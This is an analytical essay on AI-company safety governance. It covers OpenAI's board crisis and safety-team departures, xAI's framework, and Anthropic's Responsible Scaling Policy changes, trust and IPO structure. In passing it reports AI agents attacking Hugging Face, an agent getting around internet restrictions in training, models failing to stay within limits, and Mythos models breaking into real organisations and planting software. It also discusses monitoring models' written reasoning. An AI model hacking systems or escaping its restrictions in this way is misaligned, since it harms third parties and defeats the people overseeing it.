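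AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the policy achieved "very little risk reduction" and that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The criticism looks fair. A model that lies in 49% of such tests would pass, and a model could be honest under pressure and still be dangerous in other ways. By June 2026 xAI had dropped these figures from its policy and was describing loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", even though its founder had paid for research on the subject 11 years earlier.

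The delay is partly excusable because xAI was a new company in 2023 and had to build a model before it could test one, but that doesn't excuse the contents of its 2025 policy. The policy's tests were made by people connected to the movement, but the movement's influence did not produce strict limits. An adviser can suggest a benchmark without having the power to decide what score is good enough, and xAI's founder, who could have insisted on a stricter score, did not.

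## What happened at OpenAI when safety staff and company leaders disagreed?

People worried about AI catastrophe sat on OpenAI's board, led one of its research teams and wrote its safety reports. Between 2023 and 2026, several of them publicly fell out with its leaders, which makes OpenAI a useful case for seeing how much such people can do when the rest of the company wants something else.

Much of the evidence about the earliest quarrel comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started xAI, sued the company in 2024 over its change from a charity into a business. Former directors and executives testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026, and the jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI's directors had been right about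 Sam Altman, its chief executive. Musk's lawyers wanted to damage Altman, so the testimony they chose was one-sided, but it was unusually detailed.

### The board fires Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. The four members who voted against him were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

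Toner and McCauley had ties to the safety movement. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy paid to set up. McCauley was a trustee of the British charity that housed 80,000 Hours. Sutskever also feared uncontrolled superintelligence, but he came to that fear as a leading AI researcher. D'Angelo had no known connection to the movement.

The board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*), but gave no examples. At the trial, Toner said there had been no single cause and described a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). McCauley spoke of repeated crises and a toxic culture in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. According to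 Piedmont Exedra, she also said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

The testimony most closely related to safety came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board of directors had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her account warrants more caution than Murati's. None of the testimony concerned pathogens, and nobody said that Altman was about to release a catastrophic model.

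The directors' complaint still mattered for safety. A board responsible for stopping dangerous projects can do so only if the chief executive tells it the truth about them. The directors wanted a chief executive they could believe, and anyone who expected the technology to become very dangerous had a strong reason to insist on one.

The directors' evidence against Altman had weaknesses. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and prepared a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. He testified in October 2025 that most of its screenshots, perhaps all, came from Murati. He had not checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion on the safety review Altman had allegedly misreported, and did not know whether the model was eventually reviewed. He had come to think that secondhand knowledge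 should lead to further investigation, and he said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

In court, Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal". Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that when Musk's lawyer listed the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it. OpenAI's lawyer had hinted at another explanation for the dismissal when she questioned Sutskever. She asked about Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy, then about Holden Karnofsky and his wife Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for an OpenAI director, and he once told Altman that he supported removing her.

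After dismissing Altman, the remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The theory that Toner acted for Anthropic cannot explain the vote, although the merger discussion looks bad for her given her ties. There was no majority without Sutskever and D'Angelo, and Sutskever had objected to Toner's paper, was "not excited" about a merger, and had spent a year on his own case against Altman.

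### Why the directors lost

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but almost no other power. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary. Many employees were also about to be able to sell their shares at a high price, and they could expect that sale to fall through if the company collapsed.

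Money does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own shares. He signed the employees' letter as a "Hail Mary" to save the company, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

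Sutskever recalled a meeting where executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her answer makes sense for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, since a charity can in principle decide that its own project does more harm than good. But it had little chance of persuading executives who were trying to save the company, and Sutskever thought she was wrong in the circumstances.

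Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Belfield had argued in 2020 that AI workers can influence their employers because companies cannot easily replace them. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used that influence against the directors who were most worried about safety.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Yet about four weeks after Altman returned, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, with thresholds for biological and cyberattack risks. Those thresholds evidently did not depend on Toner and McCauley staying on the board, and Altman did not use his victory to stop them.

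### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI had announced a Superalignment team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had come from DeepMind. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than they are. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over those four years.

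The promise covered only computing power secured by mid-2023, so if OpenAI's total later grew fourfold, the team's share would fall to 5% even if OpenAI kept the promise. It also didn't specify how much the team would get in any particular year, so a manager could always say that the large allocation was coming later.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI never came close to the 20% and that its leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Some of those people said nobody had made clear how to calculate the figure. Leike gave a less exact account under his own name when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. He wanted them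 to spend much more effort preparing for the next generations of models, and he thought the subjects they neglected included security, preparedness and alignment.

Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Sutskever left the same week and said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI under Altman and Brockman. That is hard to reconcile with his 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, which was not yet public. Departing staff also had a financial reason not to criticise OpenAI. Vox reported that month that the company's exit documents let it cancel former employees' shares if they did. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from those terms.

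OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks. Leike's move is part of a pattern that makes the companies harder to compare, because each dispute at OpenAI sent some of the staff most worried about AI risk to a competitor that already had many people with the same concern.

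The Superalignment team wanted chips for research, but so did the people selling products. The team could not block a release, and after November 2023 it had no member on the board. It relied mainly on a public promise that only the company's leaders could enforce. OpenAI has always defended its commercial work by arguing that research needs computing power and products pay for it. When a lawyer put a version of this argument to Campbell at the trial, she agreed that commercial AI takes a great deal of computing power, but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her own team, which studied how ready the company and the world were for very powerful AI. OpenAI offered its members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work, and left.

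A month before Leike resigned, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on it, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing sensitive material, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI said it did not fire him for raising security concerns. Two and a half years later, the company had a very similar dispute with three other researchers.

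### Permission to match a careless rival

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, removing persuasion from the tracked risks. The revision also said OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

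There is a reasonable argument for letting OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival releases a model without comparable ones. If the rival's model will help anyone work with a known pathogen, a would-be attacker can use it whatever OpenAI does, so strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent little harm and still get in the way of legitimate biologists. But the argument has two weaknesses. An attacker can get more help from two models with different strengths than from one, and the company that wants to relax its rules also judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. If several companies have such a clause, one careless release can lead all of them to loosen their rules.

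Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had ruled out comparisons with competitors' chatbots for this reason, but by October 2024 Anthropic had added a similar exception in a footnote. Anthropic did this despite its founders' beliefs, so OpenAI's clause is poor evidence that OpenAI weakened its rules because it had lost its safety staff.

Most public objections to the revision came from outside OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that it had also stopped requiring tests of specially adapted versions of a model in most cases, and had not included this in its list of changes. No group of current staff is known to have fought the revision, and the leadership of Preparedness was changing at the time. Employees who disliked it could only advise, because the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI does not appear to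 have announced any use of the clause since then.

### Who runs safety in 2026?

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led its safety systems group since 2024, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. It links Heidecke's departure to the restructuring, not to a dispute over a particular model.

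The merger could help or hinder safety staff. Those who report to research may hear about a risky training run before it starts, while it is still easy to change. But their boss is also responsible for improving the models, and must settle conflicts between that aim and safety before the chief executive hears about them. The merger cannot have been a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which took place from 11 to 13 July, just after the merger was reported.

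In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which the company denied. The newspaper said OpenAI regarded the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing. TNW repeated the story without asking OpenAI for comment, and later admitted that it should have asked. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides agree that senior people inside existing teams now look after biology and cybersecurity separately, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this still counts as a team. The arrangement may be enough for known risks, because OpenAI's rules allow a release to be held back over a single risk category. It is more worrying for dangers that don't fit within one category. The Hugging Face attack was both a cyberattack and a failure to keep AI agents under control, and someone has to be responsible for noticing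 that combination.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI said on 1 October that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI systems.

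All three had spoken openly in September. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety oversight bodies, gives their side. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI was still making up the rules for such work. Balesni had been working with other companies on a joint commitment, and says he discussed this with directors and top executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to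 remove her access, that IT failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

Balesni's project concerned monitorability. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and staff can read it for signs that a model is planning something it should not. Some possible designs would do more of this reasoning in a form people cannot read. The Information had published an article about supposed new designs of that kind. The three deny leaking it and say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

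They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety groups. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.

OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what it was, and said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that preserving monitorability needed an industry-wide commitment and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. Korbak said managers had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no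 details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was justified in firing the three researchers. A company has good reasons to control what its staff tell other organisations about unreleased models, and the researchers have an obvious interest in describing their conduct as normal. OpenAI also tolerated a good deal of public criticism from them in September, which is some evidence that it didn't fire them for their opinions. The argument about METR is harder for OpenAI to answer. Employees who work with outside investigators have to share sensitive information, and if the rules are unclear, the sensible response to these dismissals is to share less. That would weaken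 the investigations even if OpenAI had a valid reason in all three cases.

David Robinson resigned the same month. He had worked at OpenAI for more than three years and had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, quoted by Mint, he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to learn from people who manage dangerous technology in other fields, such as nuclear engineers and aviation specialists. He also wanted new science that would show whether models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone built much more capable ones.

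Robinson had a good view of the company but very little power over it, since someone who writes the safety report usually learns of a decision when it is nearly final. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but found this next to impossible because the company was moving so fast. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and catching bad behaviour earlier in training, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

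### What made OpenAI pause?

That reply is largely true of 2026, and that year's decisions are the best evidence against the view that safety always lost. OpenAI described its August pauses in a September post, *Path to Astra*. Reuters and the Press Trust of India covered the other decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattack |
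| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models near release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents |
| By 25 September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in a training run had got around internet restrictions on 20 September |
| Reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given |

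Each of these decisions came shortly after an incident or a bad test result. The pauses also set OpenAI back, since it delayed its largest training run and gave up a flagship release. These setbacks were limited, however. OpenAI began to release Astra itself in early September, after rating it critical for cyberattack, and reserved its strongest hacking abilities for a small group. On 29 September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an updated version of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price.

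Staff had been asking for a slower pace before most of this happened. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for one. This appears to be Pacing the Frontier, the petition that Korbak and colleagues say 394 OpenAI employees signed. In November 2023, several hundred OpenAI employees had forced the board to give way in five days by threatening to leave. The 394 made no such threat, which gave managers much less reason to hurry. The petition also appeared in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects on the August pauses.

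Safety staff probably mattered more in another way, because someone had to trace the attack, run the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and tell the company's leaders what the results meant. Korbak and Balesni both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The Preparedness Framework mattered too, because it already called for a halt at the critical level. A company with no such rules and nobody investigating might have had the same incidents and carried on. But OpenAI had the staff and the rules in earlier years, when it did not stop its largest training runs, and the incidents were what had changed.

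Outside pressure may have influenced OpenAI's decision to announce the August pause. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack private. The Senate investigation began only in September, but Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had started its inquiry into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. OpenAI may therefore already have been thinking about regulators when it announced the pause. It also wanted to sell shares to the public, and a second attack would have badly hurt those plans.

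Outside pressure explains OpenAI's use of independent evaluators better than it explains the pauses. In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. California had just sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and cites the voluntary White House accord on AI safety that the company signed in September. The lawsuit, at least, cannot have started the programme, because OpenAI was already finalising contracts in early October.

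The agreement with METR, six weeks after the dismissals, addresses the three researchers' worst fear but does not fully meet what they asked for. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but calls the terms a retreat from that promise. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

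## Did Anthropic's founders hold to their priorities as the company grew?

Anthropic's leaders have a record of safety work themselves, whereas safety staff at OpenAI had to persuade leaders who often wanted something else. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Daniela Amodei chairs its board, and the seven founders have stayed together since 2021. If they drop a safety commitment, they can blame competitors or governments, but they can't say a sceptical boss overruled them.

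### Holding back, then leading

Anthropic's decision not to release the first version of its model Claude was its earliest act of restraint and may also have been its most expensive. It trained the model in spring 2022 and, as it explained a year later in "Core Views on AI Safety", used it for safety research. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became a household name. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the spread of dangerous technology, which was the founders' original worry about AI and had nothing to do with pathogens.

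After conversations with Amodei, the early investor Dustin Moskovitz and the writer Gwern Branwen both believed that Anthropic would build models near the frontier for research but would not release anything better than its rivals were already selling. Some employees later said that this had been a general inclination and never a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its competitors' models. It is hard to say that Amodei broke a promise when none was written down, but he left at least two well-informed people with a belief that turned out to be wrong.

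By the time it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic was aiming to lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Self-improving machines were the longest-standing fear among people in the founders' circle, and Anthropic's 2024 policy included a threshold for this ability.

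### The smaller changes

Critics say that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) several times before 2026 without drawing attention to the changes. The policy texts mostly support this claim, although some changes matter more than others.

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text | Is the criticism fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the next safety level | 2023: define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model | 2024: no such promise | Yes. Anthropic could now build a model before deciding what the next level required |
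| Preparing for a pause | 2023: manage plans and finances so that the company can afford one | 2024: write procedures for a pause and rehearse them | Partly. The preparation stayed but the money went |
| Time between tests | 2023: at least every three months | 2024: every six months | Yes, but a modest change, which Anthropic explained openly |
| Theft by employees | March 2025: ASL-3 security covers employees in general | May 2025: it excludes those with standing access to systems that handle the weights | Yes. The change took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first ASL-3 model |

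The change on employees is the most awkward because of its timing. Stopping a trusted engineer from stealing a file is much harder than stopping an outside criminal, so the narrower standard may simply have been the one Anthropic could meet. But Anthropic wrote the standard in advance so that it would have to either meet it or wait.

### The promise to pause

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to stop training if a model came close to ASL-3 before the matching security was ready. The version in force in 2025 kept the core of this rule. If one model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic didn't yet have, the company would not train another model of equal or greater ability until that security was in place. Both promises applied whatever other companies did, with exceptions for emergencies and, from 2024, for a rival's carelessness.

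Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic now says it will delay development if its leaders think both the risk of catastrophe and the company's lead over its competitors are significant. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for safety work, and regular Risk Reports on how dangerous the company thinks its models are. Outsiders review some of these reports, and METR criticized the first one in May 2026.

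Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, led the rewrite. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he accepted significant responsibility for it and said he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he began soon after joining Anthropic. He thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but conceded that it had let people believe it was bound by it.

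A good argument supports his complaint about distortion. A company that must stop when it can't meet a standard has a strong motive to decide that it has met the standard, or that its model is just below the threshold. It would have less reason to fool itself if it only had to publish an honest estimate of the risk.

Anthropic gave further reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade the public of the danger. Governments had not followed with rules for all AI developers. The company also thought it could not, on its own, meet the security requirements for the highest levels. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead.

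The obvious objection is that a promise to stop is useful only when stopping is inconvenient, and competitors were always going to make it inconvenient. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals. Its founders had also hoped that their policy would spread and become law, but critics note that Anthropic did not always help this happen. When California legislators drafted SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic asked them to remove the state's power to act before a disaster. It later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not fully endorse the bill.

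Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry, telling TIME that without clear trigger points the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. METR had prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to thresholds, so he had reason to be disappointed, but he also understood why the company had changed course.

The rewrite complicates the claim that safety-focused people brought their priorities into AI companies. Karnofsky, who had as strong a record of worrying about catastrophe as anyone in the industry, joined Anthropic and then argued for removing its strictest rule, so it is hard to describe the change as commercial managers overruling people who cared about safety. He may have been right that the rule did little good, or years of sharing the company's problems may have changed what seemed reasonable to him. His post on LessWrong is consistent with either explanation.

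### What did the priorities cost?

The rewrite took effect in the same week as a public quarrel with the US Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which had a defense contract worth up to $200 million, refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. A federal judge in California blocked one of the sanctions in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order.

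Anthropic clearly held to a principle when doing so was expensive, but the principle was not the one in its safety policy. Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable to choose targets without human supervision and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy. Neither limit concerned pathogens, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. The surveillance limit has some connection to the founders' larger fears, because a permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition and Anthropic has long worried about authoritarian uses of AI. But holding to that limit isn't good evidence that they would give up money to prevent a biological attack.

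The company has been more flexible about the same worry elsewhere. In a 2025 memo to staff, Amodei defended seeking investment from the Gulf states, though he expected people to call it hypocritical and admitted that the hope of more money later could give such investors soft power. He proposed accepting only money that came without conditions.

Anthropic's limits on its Mythos models relate more directly to catastrophic risk. In April 2026 it released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic said the model was very good at finding and exploiting such weaknesses. The RSP had no cyber threshold that required this restriction, so the decision depended on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders. The cost is difficult to estimate, because the selected organisations included some of the richest customers in the world, and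 a company short of computing power might have had to ration an expensive model anyway.

Anthropic paused some testing and training in summer 2026 after accidents involving its models. On 30 July, it disclosed that they had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Software that Mythos 5 had planted in a public code library ran on 15 systems. Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside testers and, for several weeks, stopped using the riskier environments where its models learn by trial and error. It described both steps in a post on 31 August and disclosed a fourth incident in September.

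Loss of control and hacking are both catastrophic-risk concerns, but a company worried only about legal liability would also have stopped a test that kept breaking into other people's computers. The disclosure came two weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, so its rival's trouble may have prompted Anthropic to investigate. Anthropic's pauses were narrower than OpenAI's, which delayed OpenAI's largest training run. They show that Anthropic responds to a visible failure, but the old RSP made the harder promise to stop before one happened.

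| Case | What it cost | Was catastrophic risk the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back Claude, 2022 | Probably the lead in consumer chatbots | Yes, fear of speeding up a dangerous technology |
| Defense Department, 2026 | A contract, federal customers and political favour | Mostly not |
| Limits on Mythos, 2026 | Some sales, of unknown size | Yes, for cyberattack |
| Pauses, July and August 2026 | Weeks of some training and testing | Partly, but only after real break-ins |

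### Who could overrule the founders?

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address the worry that its leaders might not hold to their priorities under greater pressure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company's success. They hold Class T shares, which have no economic value but let them choose directors, and they also choose their own successors.

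The trust gained its power to elect directors in stages. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, seven weeks after the RSP rewrite. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps left one of the trust's four board seats in May and that it was still empty on 7 October. His departure left the board with three trust-appointed directors and three others, and the charter at the time let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie.

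The stock-market listing changed the rules again. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can "generally" elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The founders, through a company called Founder LLC, hold a single Class F share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. The word "generally" matters because of the seventh seat. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press report, gives this division:

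| Seats | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to any appointment or removal |

The Associated Press expected the founders to control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that public companies normally need independent directors on it, but that Anthropic has used an exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei.

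If the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagrees, they can't give him an order or dismiss him, because the trust has no part in daily management. They can replace their three directors with people who share their view, but to win a vote of the full board they also need the seventh director, whom they can't install or remove without the committee's consent. So if the founders' three directors back the chief executive, the trust can stop him only with the vote of the seventh director, who must be acceptable to the founders.

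Each of the seven founders in Founder LLC has one vote, so any four can decide how the Class F share votes. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary stockholders. Ben Mann isn't a member and has no part in the 50.1%, though Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes a statement in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder.

Founder control can end. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, explains that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back, without payment, the share that gives them control. The trust would then keep its right to appoint directors, and ordinary stockholders would choose the rest. For now the founders have much more power than the trust, which is mainly a plan for what happens after them.

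Stockholders can also get rid of the trust. A 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described three ways to amend it. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change, the trustees and directors could agree on one until the trust gained its board majority, or a supermajority of stockholders can make one without the trustees. The article called the last route a failsafe and said the required supermajority would grow over time, but it did not give the percentages. In October 2026, loops complained that the trust agreement was still not public.

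Mowshowitz concludes from the new prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Employees get Class E shares, which carry votes on certain special matters almost in proportion to the stock each person has pledged to charity. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff wouldn't need to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did to defeat their board in 2023, because the company's charter gives them a vote.

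This arrangement can be defended. If the founders really are the people most worried about catastrophe, protecting them from outside investors protects the priority they give to it, and a trust that could easily remove them might do harm. But this defence depends entirely on the founders continuing to judge well, and the trust was supposed to guard against the possibility that they wouldn't. The trustees are also less likely than the original group to overrule the founders on a technical question. Paul Christiano, who had spent his career on AI safety, has left. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and in October 2026 the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

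### A public company with a mission

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Reuters had expected the company to be worth about $1.5 trillion, which would make it by far the largest listed public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term good.

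In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis explained the advantage of a public benefit corporation. He said Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer, even if they thought he would run the site badly, because their duty was to the stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to consider more than the price.

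Anthropic's directors are permitted to pursue the public benefit, but only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue them for neglecting it, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not stockholders. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether Anthropic would rethink its guardrails if it began losing customers to Chinese models that answer almost anything. A legal paper that Fortune described in June 2026 judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but argued that it had not solved the underlying conflict because investors could end the trust.

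Ordinary stockholders can't outvote the founders, so they have little direct power to force a change of policy. Pressure will probably be financial. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, found that Anthropic must pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of these agreements. In mid-2026 the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, or 29% of that sum. It could easily afford to stop training for a few months, especially as customers would go on paying for existing models. Pausing for several years or withdrawing its main products would be harder to afford.

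The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These pledges are evidence of generosity and fit the one Dario Amodei signed as a student. They weaken the suspicion that the founders want personal luxury, but they do much less to remove the incentive to grow the company, because a founder who believes donations save lives has an unselfish reason to want a higher share price.

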